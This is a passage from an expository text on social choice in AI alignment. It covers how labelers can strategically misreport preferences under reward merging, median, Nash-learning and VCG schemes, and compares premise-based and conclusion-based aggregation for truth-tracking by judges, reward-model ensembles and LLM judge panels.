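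If rewards cannot be negative, drawing one labeler at random and following that person's favourite policy guarantees a ratio of $1/k$. Each labeler has a $1/k$ chance of being drawn, and whoever is drawn gets at least as much reward as under any other policy. So the bound cannot be lowered for such rewards.

The bound concerns only how reports determine the final policy, so it applies whether a developer sums the rewards, pools separately trained policies, or holds a vote over whole policies. It also applies if stakeholders submit finished policies instead of comparisons. If submitting one's own best policy were always the best strategy, the whole process from true rewards to final policy would be strategy-proof and so subject to the bound. Alamdari and colleagues propose voting rules over whole policies that do not depend on the scale of rewards. These rules are still subject to the bound,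 because the labelers in the proof already have rewards that run from 0 to 1.

Log-linear pooling is easy to manipulate because it gives the same policy as training on the merged reward. Suppose the three labelers in the first example each submit a trained policy, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives a and b equal probability. The policy trained on labeler 1's true weights outputs b 92.4% of the time, while one trained on the false weights (1, −2) outputs b 99.9996% of the time.

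| How developers merge the policies | Probability of b, honest | Probability of b, false policy |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear pool | 7.6% | 69.7% |
| Linear pool | 31.3% | 33.8% |
| Majority vote | 0% | 0% |

The two versions of labeler 1's policy would look almost the same to anyone who used them, but they have opposite effects on the log-linear pool. Under linear pooling, labeler 1 controls only a third of the probability, and its honest policy already puts most of that third on b. Labeler 1 can still gain by misreporting because the KL penalty stops the honest policy from always giving b.

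### When choices are independent

The bound assumes that labelers may rank many competing options in any order. If a policy instead makes many separate choices between two responses, more rules are strategy-proof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. It assumes that a policy's value to a person is the sum of its values over the queries, and that each person's utility is linear in known features. People can then vote on each query separately, and any voting rule is strategy-proof if extra support never hurts a response and unanimous support decides the outcome.

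This resembles majority voting on propositions with no logical connection. It would not cover the shared website, where a budget linked the three steps.

Drawing a labeler at random for each query is also strategy-proof. It is a form of linear pooling, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a single model can reproduce its average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as desired. But they also prove that its worst-case welfare loss has no limit. This is consistent with the guarantee of $1/k$ because they measure welfare relative to a coin toss, so it can be negative.

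Suppose nine labelers each prefer the first of two responses by 0.1, and a tenth prefers the second by 1. The second response has the higher total, but a labeler drawn at random would pick the first 90% of the time.

| How welfare is measured | Best response | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's less preferred response is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A coin toss is worth 0 | 0.05 | −0.04 |

For the same policies and preferences, the random draw achieves 91% of the possible welfare by the first measure but does worse than a coin toss by the second. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that random selection lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in four datasets of real human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley problems. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data still did worse than they would have under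 a coin toss.

### Taking the median of the weights

To limit misreporting without such a large loss, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It works in five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of reward weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough to contain the labeler's reported weights with high probability.
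3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median of each weight across labelers. Repeat this for every possible pick, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians. This is the pessimistic part.
5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The guarantee needs the hyperrectangle assumption, which says that the average feature values policies can produce must fill a box, so that a policy can set any feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others. The best policy then sets a feature to the top of its range if the merged weight is positive and to the bottom if the weight is negative. Only the sign matters, so the median acts as a majority vote on whether each feature should be high or low. A labeler who wants a feature to be high gains nothing by reporting a negative weight, so the algorithm is strategy-proof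 if it knows the reported weights exactly.

The assumption is demanding because features can conflict. Response b has more of the first feature than response a but less of the second, so a policy that can only choose between them can't raise one feature without lowering the other. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict this way too. In the first example, labeler 1 couldn't gain by misreporting when the median was used, but with some other weights, a labeler can.

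| | Weights | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | (2, 1.5) | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Labeler 2 | (0, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Labeler 3 | (3, 0.4) | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| Median, everyone honest | (2, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Median if labeler 1 reports (−1, 1.5) | (0, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 |

Honest reports lead to b, but labeler 1 prefers a and gets it by lying about the first weight. The lie moves the median for that weight from 2, which is the value labeler 1 believes is right, to 0. Labeler 1 gives up agreement on a premise to get the preferred conclusion, as member 3 did by voting falsely on the candidate's research. Someone who cared only about the merged weights would have no reason to lie. A majority vote between a and b would have chosen a without any lie, because labelers 1 and 2 both prefer it.

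Even when the box assumption holds, a small incentive to misreport remains because the weights are only estimates. If a labeler has a weak preference, the confidence region may include both positive and negative weights, so the labeler can exaggerate to reduce the risk of being misread. The possible gain from misreporting is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The gain also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover every policy that training might produce, not just the best one, because a false report could push the result towards any of them.

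If everyone reports honestly, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the loss of average welfare by

$$C_1 \sqrt{\frac{d \log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\, k\, \kappa^{*} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $\kappa^{*}$ is larger when the comparisons cover the best policy poorly. The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average, and it falls as labelers are added. The second term comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To halve both terms, ignoring the logarithms, developers would need four times as many labelers and 64 times as many comparisons from each.

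The first term depends on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their average as the group grows. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose 60% of labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1. The average is −0.34 and the median is 0.1, however many labelers there are. The median rule sets the feature high, while the policy with the highest average reward sets it low, so adding labelers does not always bring the method closer to the best policy.

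### Ordinary reward learning and Nash learning

Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse a simple version of ordinary reward learning, in which the deployed model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, and the queries are the same in training and use. If labelers choose noisily, any of them can gain by exaggerating their preferences, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain. The incentive disappears as their choices become perfectly consistent, because each comparison then acts as a vote on one query, and someone who always picks their preferred response can't exaggerate any further.

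This doesn't apply to training that searches many responses for the highest-scoring one. In the ideal case, such training selects the Borda winner, and a vote on one pair of responses can affect how another pair is ranked. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that annotators can therefore have an incentive to misreport.

In the 60–30–10 example, b has a slightly higher Borda score than a, the largest group's favourite. Members of that group rank c last, but some could falsely report that they prefer c to b. If more than 10% of all annotators lie in this way, b's score falls below a's and a wins. The lie also raises the average reward, because honest reporting produced a poor result.

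A single annotator among thousands could rarely achieve this alone, so the incentive matters most for groups that coordinate. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures the value of a lie by how many extra honest votes would benefit a voter as much. For Borda count, this number has an upper limit that does not depend on how many people vote. If each honest voter receives enough extra votes, honesty becomes the best strategy whatever the others do. The result is about elections, but it suggests that a platform might reduce lying by letting annotators contribute additional honest comparisons.

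People can also manipulate Nash learning by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses a, b, c, another 30% rank them b, a, c, and the remaining 30% rank them c, b, a. Response b beats both others head-to-head, so the maximal lottery always selects it. If the first group falsely ranks c above b, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the lottery selects a and b with probability 40% each and c with probability 20%. For someone in the first group who values the responses at 1, 0.3 and 0, this raises the expected reward from 0.3 to 0.52.

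Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a limit on how much influence a group can gain by misreporting. Even if the group lies, the probability that the policy gives to its favourite response must stay below a ceiling that depends on the group's size. The ceiling reaches 100% only for a group that contains everyone. Without a KL penalty, neither ordinary reward learning nor Nash learning meets this condition, because a group with 51% of the votes can get its favourite every time. The group can do this without lying, so the condition limits power more than dishonesty. For example, a majority vote between two responses is strategy-proof but still violates the condition.

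Drawing a person at random meets the condition perfectly, but developers can't do this using only pooled comparisons. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pair is tied, and would also be tied if half ranked them b, a, c and half ranked them c, a, b. Yet a is the favourite of half the population in the first case and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues work out which population shares could have produced the data and build a policy that fits them.

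Incentives can also depend on what happens after training. *The Alignment Game* (2025) studies two parties who repeatedly curate a model's outputs. If both care only about the long-run result, neither gains by misreporting, because their influence comes from the curation process. The proof does not cover a large group of annotators.

### Paying for honest answers

The $1/k$ bound assumes that labelers care only about the policy. Developers can use payments to change what a labeler gains from lying. The best-known payment scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else.

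Suppose the rewards in the first example are amounts of money. Without labeler 1, the other two would get a, which is worth 1 to them in total. If labeler 1's false report switches the result to b, the other two get nothing, so labeler 1 owes 1, which is more than the 0.25 gained by misreporting. If everyone is honest, the policy gives a and nobody pays, since no single labeler's report changes the result.

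*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 scheme by Sun and colleagues that applies this idea to fine-tuning with several reward models. The scheme acts on rewards, before training produces a policy. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken proposed an auction the same year that lets advertisers influence a language model's answers, so it acts on outputs.

Both need people to put numbers on how much they value different results, which is hard. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, instead estimate each participant's costs from pairwise comparisons and calculate payments from those estimates. With high probability, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions each participant answers. The scheme acts on the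 learned costs, which play the role of rewards. They tested it in a simulated electricity market where households shift their energy use, and did not train a model with it.

VCG payments have drawbacks for AI training. They measure preferences in money, so people who can afford to pay more have more influence. Two labelers who exaggerate together may also avoid paying, because neither changes the result alone. Developers normally pay annotators instead of charging them, although they could add a fixed wage to the VCG charges without changing the incentives.

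Another scheme rewards honesty with influence instead of payments. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts the weight of each worker's feedback over time. It gives the most weight to the most accurate worker, and the paper proves that a median rule performs worse in this setting because it cannot do so. The scheme changes how feedback is combined, so it is on the reward side. But it only makes sense if some answers are more accurate than others, which may not be the case when labelers disagree about values.

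Older schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The economics survey mentions output agreement, which rewards matching answers, and the Bayesian truth serum, which can elicit honest opinions when nobody can check them. Both schemes apply to the comparisons, before anyone fits a reward. When people really disagree, simple output agreement gives a minority a reason to copy the majority.

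### What labelers want

How much of this matters in practice depends on what labelers care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers want to influence the final policy, like outcome-oriented voters in judgment aggregation. They contrast this with earlier work by Hao and Duan, in which labelers want to influence the estimated reward. If we treat rewards as premises and the policy as the conclusion, Hao and Duan's labelers are closer to reason-oriented voters. As the second median example showed, only labelers who care about the final policy may want to lie about a weight on which the group already agrees with them.

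Many paid annotators may fit neither description, because someone who will never use the model has little reason to care about its policy or its reward function. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats low effort as the main problem, because tired or unmonitored annotators may give random answers to save time. Random answers make an annotator's preferences seem weaker, which reduces that person's influence, while strategic annotators try to increase theirs.

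Labelers are more likely to be outcome-oriented when they have a stake in the result, like advertisers who want a chatbot to mention their products or campaigners who vote on its principles. Such labelers are also more likely to know how developers will combine the answers, and to coordinate with each other.

The theorems show when people have a reason to misreport, but not how often they do. Some evidence from outside AI suggests people miss many chances to vote strategically. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyses 115 elections in which groups of four chose a leader to take a quiz that determined everyone's payout. Participants rated their own willingness to lead and ranked the others, and the two most willing faced each other in a runoff. In about 70% of the elections, at least one person could have got a result they preferred by acting differently.

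## Which route is more often right

Stakeholders sometimes disagree because some of them are mistaken, not because they want different things. Questions such as whether a candidate's results hold up, or whether the law allows an assistant to copy a competitor's reviews, may have a right answer that nobody knows for certain. We can then compare merging methods by how often they find the right answer. In small groups the two voting procedures do about equally well, and in large ones voting on the premises usually does better. For AI models, the comparison depends mainly on how much of each model's estimate the merging preserves and on how many mistakes the models share.

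### The jury theorem

The main tool is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is independently right with the same probability $p$, which is above one half. The majority is then right with probability

$$M = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For $n \geq 3$, the majority's probability of being right is higher than $p$, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three people, 92% with eleven and more than 99.99% with 101.

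The theorem also implies that when each person is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 35% of the time, and in a group of 101 only 2%.

Bovens and Rabinowicz note in *Democracy and Argument* that some of the assumptions can be relaxed. People may differ in competence as long as their average competence is above one half, and opinion leaders may have some influence on them as long as it is not overwhelming.

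### Three judges, two premises

Suppose three judges decide on tenure, which requires good teaching and good research. Each judge is right about each premise with probability 0.7, and all their mistakes are independent. The table gives the probability that each procedure reaches the right verdict.

| Truth | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Exactly one true | 0.83 | 0.89 |
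| Neither true | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure needs a correct majority on each, which has probability $0.784^2 \approx 0.61$. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge votes for tenure only if they are right about both premises, which has probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$. A majority of three such judges is right slightly less often than a single judge.

If exactly one premise is true, each judge wrongly supports tenure with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. At least two of the three judges do so 11% of the time, whereas the premise-based procedure wrongly grants tenure 17% of the time.

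With three judges, the procedures disagree only when the votes match the original tenure committee's, with one judge accepting both premises and each of the others accepting a different one. On each premise, one yes and one no cancel out, which leaves a single yes from a judge who is right 70% of the time. If the premises are independent and each was 50% likely to be true beforehand, each is now 70% likely to be true. The chance that both are true is 49%, so refusing tenure is very slightly more likely to be right. The premise-based procedure grants tenure because it treats each premise as certain once a majority accepts it.

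Such cases are rare enough that overall accuracy is almost equal, at 80.7% for the premise-based procedure and 80.9% for the conclusion-based one. The premise-based procedure is more accurate if each premise is true more than about 51% of the time.

### Larger groups

The near-tie disappears as the group grows.

| Judges | Premise-based, both true | Conclusion-based, both true | Premise-based, one true | Conclusion-based, one true |
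|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 49% | 83% | 89% |
| 11 | 85% | 47% | 93% | 99% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 42% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 26% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When both premises are true, each judge accepts the conclusion only 49% of the time, so adding judges makes a majority for the wrong answer more likely. This probability rises slowly because 49% is close to half. In List's example, judges are right 65% of the time on each premise, so each accepts a true conclusion 42% of the time. With 101 of these judges, the conclusion-based procedure accepts a true conclusion only about 6% of the time.

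With two premises, the conclusion-based procedure avoids this failure only if each judge's accuracy is above $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71%. With $k$ premises that must all be true, this threshold is the $k$-th root of one half, which is about 93% for ten premises. List's earlier paper *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005) identifies when the discursive dilemma becomes almost certain or almost impossible in large groups. In this model, the dilemma becomes almost certain if both premises are true and accuracy is between 50% and 71%.

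The votes on the conclusion are still enough to find the right answer. In a large group of judges who are each right about each premise 70% of the time, about 49% support tenure if the candidate deserves it, and at most about 21% do if not. A committee of 101 that granted tenure with 36 or more votes would be right over 99% of the time in every case. The majority threshold causes the failure, but choosing a better one requires some knowledge of how accurate the judges are.

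De Clippel and Eliaz reach a similar result for judges who all want the right decision and vote strategically. In a large group, judges who privately oppose tenure could each vote for it one time in five. Support would then be about 59% for a deserving candidate and at most 37% for an undeserving one, so an ordinary majority would decide correctly. They prove that voting on the conclusion has an equilibrium that almost always becomes fully accurate as the group grows.

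In small groups, voting on the premises can still be better for such judges. In one of their examples, three judges consider a conclusion that holds if at least two of three premises are true. Honest votes on the premises produce the wrong conclusion 12.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for the best strategy for voting on the conclusion. Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, also study judges who want the truth, and find that setting a separate quota for each issue makes efficient use of everyone's private information in some cases but not all.

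### Right for the right reasons

A group can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. If a candidate is a good teacher but a poor researcher, a committee that gets both points wrong still correctly refuses tenure. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also ask how often a group is right for the right reasons, a distinction they develop further in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

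By this standard, the premise-based procedure always does at least as well as the conclusion-based one. It requires a correct majority on each premise, while the conclusion-based procedure requires a majority of judges who are each right about both premises. Any such majority is also a correct majority on each premise. In the three-judge example, the probability of success is 0.61 for the premise-based procedure and 0.49 for the conclusion-based one, whichever premises are true.

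Bovens and Rabinowicz find that, if only the verdict counts, the conclusion-based procedure can be right more often than the premise-based one when the group is small, the judges are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true. All three conditions make it more likely to be right by mistake, which is possible only when the conclusion is false. Bovens and Rabinowicz add that some philosophers define knowledge as true belief reached by a reliable method. On that view, a procedure that is more often right may produce more knowledge even if its reasons are sometimes wrong.

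For an AI system, the reasons matter more if developers will reuse them. If a panel refuses one request because it wrongly thinks copying reviews is illegal, the refusal may do little harm, but the finding could mislead the assistant in many later cases.

### When accepting wrongly is worse

Granting an undeserved request may do more damage than refusing a good one. Alabert and Farré (2018), in *The doctrinal paradox*, compare the procedures by a weighted sum of two error rates. One is the chance of rejecting a true conclusion. The other is the chance of accepting a false one in the hardest case, when exactly one premise is true. With equal weights, the premise-based procedure is better for every odd group of three or more and every accuracy between 50% and 100%. (This does not conflict with the near-tie above, because their measure ignores how common each case is.)

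With three judges, the conclusion-based procedure is better when the weight on false acceptance exceeds the judges' accuracy. If the judges are right 70% of the time, a false acceptance must count more than 2.3 times as much as a false rejection. In larger groups, the weight must be higher still.

*Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation* (Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, 2009) studies a family of distance-based rules that range from the premise-based procedure to the conclusion-based one, depending on how much weight they give the judges' views on the conclusion. Giving the conclusion the same weight as each premise produces the distance-based rule from the tenure example. Large groups using that rule reliably recognise a true conclusion only if the judges are right at least 62% of the time. The threshold is 50% for the premise-based procedure and 71% for the conclusion-based one.

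For two premises, this is the rule that Alabert and Farré call "path-by-path". It accepts the conclusion if the people who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. Suppose three of seven judges accept both premises, two accept only the teaching premise, and two accept only the research premise. Only two judges reject each premise, fewer than the three who accept both, so the rule grants tenure, although a direct vote would refuse it by four to three.

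Hartmann and colleagues also compare these rules with an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate the judges are and how often the premises are true. With eleven judges and a 70% chance that each premise is true, the premise-based procedure comes very close to the ideal. If the judges are also right 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure is right about 90% of the time, against 74% for the conclusion-based procedure. When the decision-maker has to guess the judges' accuracy, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it.

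### How correlated errors change the ranking

These calculations assume that a judge's mistakes about teaching and research are independent. But a judge who skims the file may well get both wrong. If every judge is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree.

The conclusion-based procedure can converge on the right answer if each judge's mistakes on the two premises are even weakly correlated. Judges who are right about each premise 70% of the time accept a true conclusion just under half the time if their mistakes are independent, and a correlation of 0.05 raises this above half. For judges who are right 60% of the time, the correlation would have to exceed 0.58.

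Mistakes that judges share limit both procedures. Suppose misleading evidence fools every judge about a given premise one time in ten. No group can then recognise two true premises more than 81% of the time, however large it is or however it votes.

The premises may also be correlated, for example if good teachers are more often good researchers. Hartmann and colleagues simulated this with seven judges and found that the correlation made little difference once they accounted for how often each premise was true.

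A different kind of connection can reverse the ranking. List describes experts who must judge whether a space shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If something is wrong, an expert may sense it without knowing which component is faulty. Suppose there are four components and one is faulty. Each expert has a 60% chance of suspecting a fault, but blames the right component only 24% of the time and each of the others 12%. With 101 experts, a direct vote on safety finds the shuttle unsafe about 98% of the time. Separate votes on the components almost never find a fault, because only about a quarter of the experts blame even the faulty one. The premise-based procedure therefore almost always rates the shuttle safe.

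### Averaging reward models or combining policies

Several reward models can imperfectly estimate the same target, such as whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers can average the models' scores and train one policy, or train a policy on each reward model and combine the policies. Combining estimates of a shared target is closer to Condorcet's setting than merging the rewards of people with different values.

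A simple model allows an exact comparison. Suppose one of two responses is better, and each reward model estimates the gap between them with an independent, bell-shaped error. Each model picks the better response 70% of the time. Each separately trained policy always gives its model's favourite, except under log-linear pooling, where the policies keep a KL penalty. The table gives the chance that the merged system favours the better response.

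| Method | 3 models | 11 models | Very many models, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of policies | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Majority vote of policies | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| Average of rewards, or log-linear pooling | 82% | 96% | 77% |

Linear pooling does not improve accuracy, because it amounts to using one policy drawn at random. The majority vote improves accuracy exactly as the jury theorem predicts. Averaging the rewards does better still because it uses the size of each estimated gap, while a vote uses only its direction. When the models are only slightly better than chance, a vote needs about 1.6 times as many of them to match the average. Exact log-linear pooling is equivalent to averaging the rewards, so merging after training does not have to reduce accuracy.

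If the models share half of their error variance, neither method can exceed 77%, however many models developers add. Reward models are likely to share errors when developers fit them to the same comparisons or start them from the same language model. Training copies with different random seeds would remove only the errors that depend on the seed.

A vote is safer when errors can be extreme. Suppose two reward models correctly put the better response ahead by 1 point, while a third puts it behind by 10. The average gap is −2.7, so averaging picks the worse response, but a vote picks the better one. This matters because training searches for responses with high scores, so it tends to find ones that a reward model badly overrates. On such responses the models may be right less than half the time, and then adding more models to the vote makes the result worse.

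Some of the experiments already described had a single target. In *LAPO*, log-linear pooling beat linear pooling, which matches the order in the table, but the base and fine-tuned models were not equally accurate judges with independent errors. McClendon's specialists had been trained on different tasks, so they were more like experts on separate premises than a jury. Neither experiment compared averaged reward models with policies trained on each of them, so neither directly tests the choice between the two routes.

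### Judging by criterion or overall

A panel of language models can judge a response on each criterion separately or give one overall verdict. If the response must meet every criterion, this is literally the choice between premise-based and conclusion-based voting.

Clifford and colleagues found that models applying the same principle agreed 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how reliable such judges are. If every comparison had a right answer and the models made independent mistakes, each would be right 84% of the time.

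Suppose a response meets all ten criteria for a good response, and each of eleven judges is right about each criterion 84% of the time. A single judge would pass it on all ten only 17% of the time, so a majority vote on the overall verdict would almost always fail it. If the panel instead decided each criterion by majority vote, as *AsymmetryZero*'s panels do, it would pass the response on all ten about 96% of the time.

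Real judges probably differ less. In the same experiment, a model agreed with itself more often than with other models, which suggests that its repeated judgments share mistakes, or at least a reading of vague principles. A model that likes a response overall may also score it too highly on every criterion. Both kinds of correlation weaken the case for separate scoring. An overall judge could also notice that an answer is wrong without being able to name the criterion it fails, as with the shuttle.

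Clifford and colleagues measured how often an overall judge and a principle-by-principle vote agreed, not which was more accurate. Their principles came from human preferences, where some disagreement reflects values rather than error, and a response could win the vote without satisfying every principle. A test of the theory would need responses whose quality is known on every criterion, a fixed rule for combining the criteria, and the same number of judgments for each method. It should also allow the overall judges a threshold other than a simple majority, since the wrong threshold can make good information look useless.

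Asking each judge about only one premise may improve accuracy. Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, study people who judge more accurately when they assess one premise instead of two, because they have more time for it. Suppose six judges assess both premises and are each right 70% of the time. A majority on each premise, with ties broken at random, is right 84% of the time. If three judges assess each premise instead, the majority is as accurate when each judge is right about 75% of the time.

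When some judges assess one premise and others assess both, Terzopoulou and Endriss weight each vote by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is that judge's accuracy. One specialist then outvotes two judges who are each right 70% of the time only if the specialist is right more than 84% of the time. They say no rule is more accurate when each premise is as likely to be true as false. However, their proof multiplies the chances of being right about each premise, which works only for rules that decide each premise separately. With the three judges above, the conclusion-based procedure was right 80.9% of the time and the premise-based one 80.7%, so the claim does not hold for all rules.

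The result of scoring by criterion also depends on how finely developers divide the criteria. Suppose copying the reviews is lawful if the site's licence permits it or a legal exemption applies. One of three overseers thinks the licence permits it, another thinks an exemption applies, and the third thinks neither is true. If they vote on whether copying is lawful, a majority says yes, but if they vote on the licence and the exemption separately, a majority rejects each. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out this instability in the premise-based procedure, which a direct vote on the final verdict avoids.

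Language-model judges can also report probabilities instead of votes. A panel that assigns a 70% probability to each of two independent criteria should assign 49% to both holding, and can then weigh that figure against how harmful a mistake would be. This keeps the criteria separate without treating a narrow majority as certain, but it works only if the reported probabilities match how often the judges are right.
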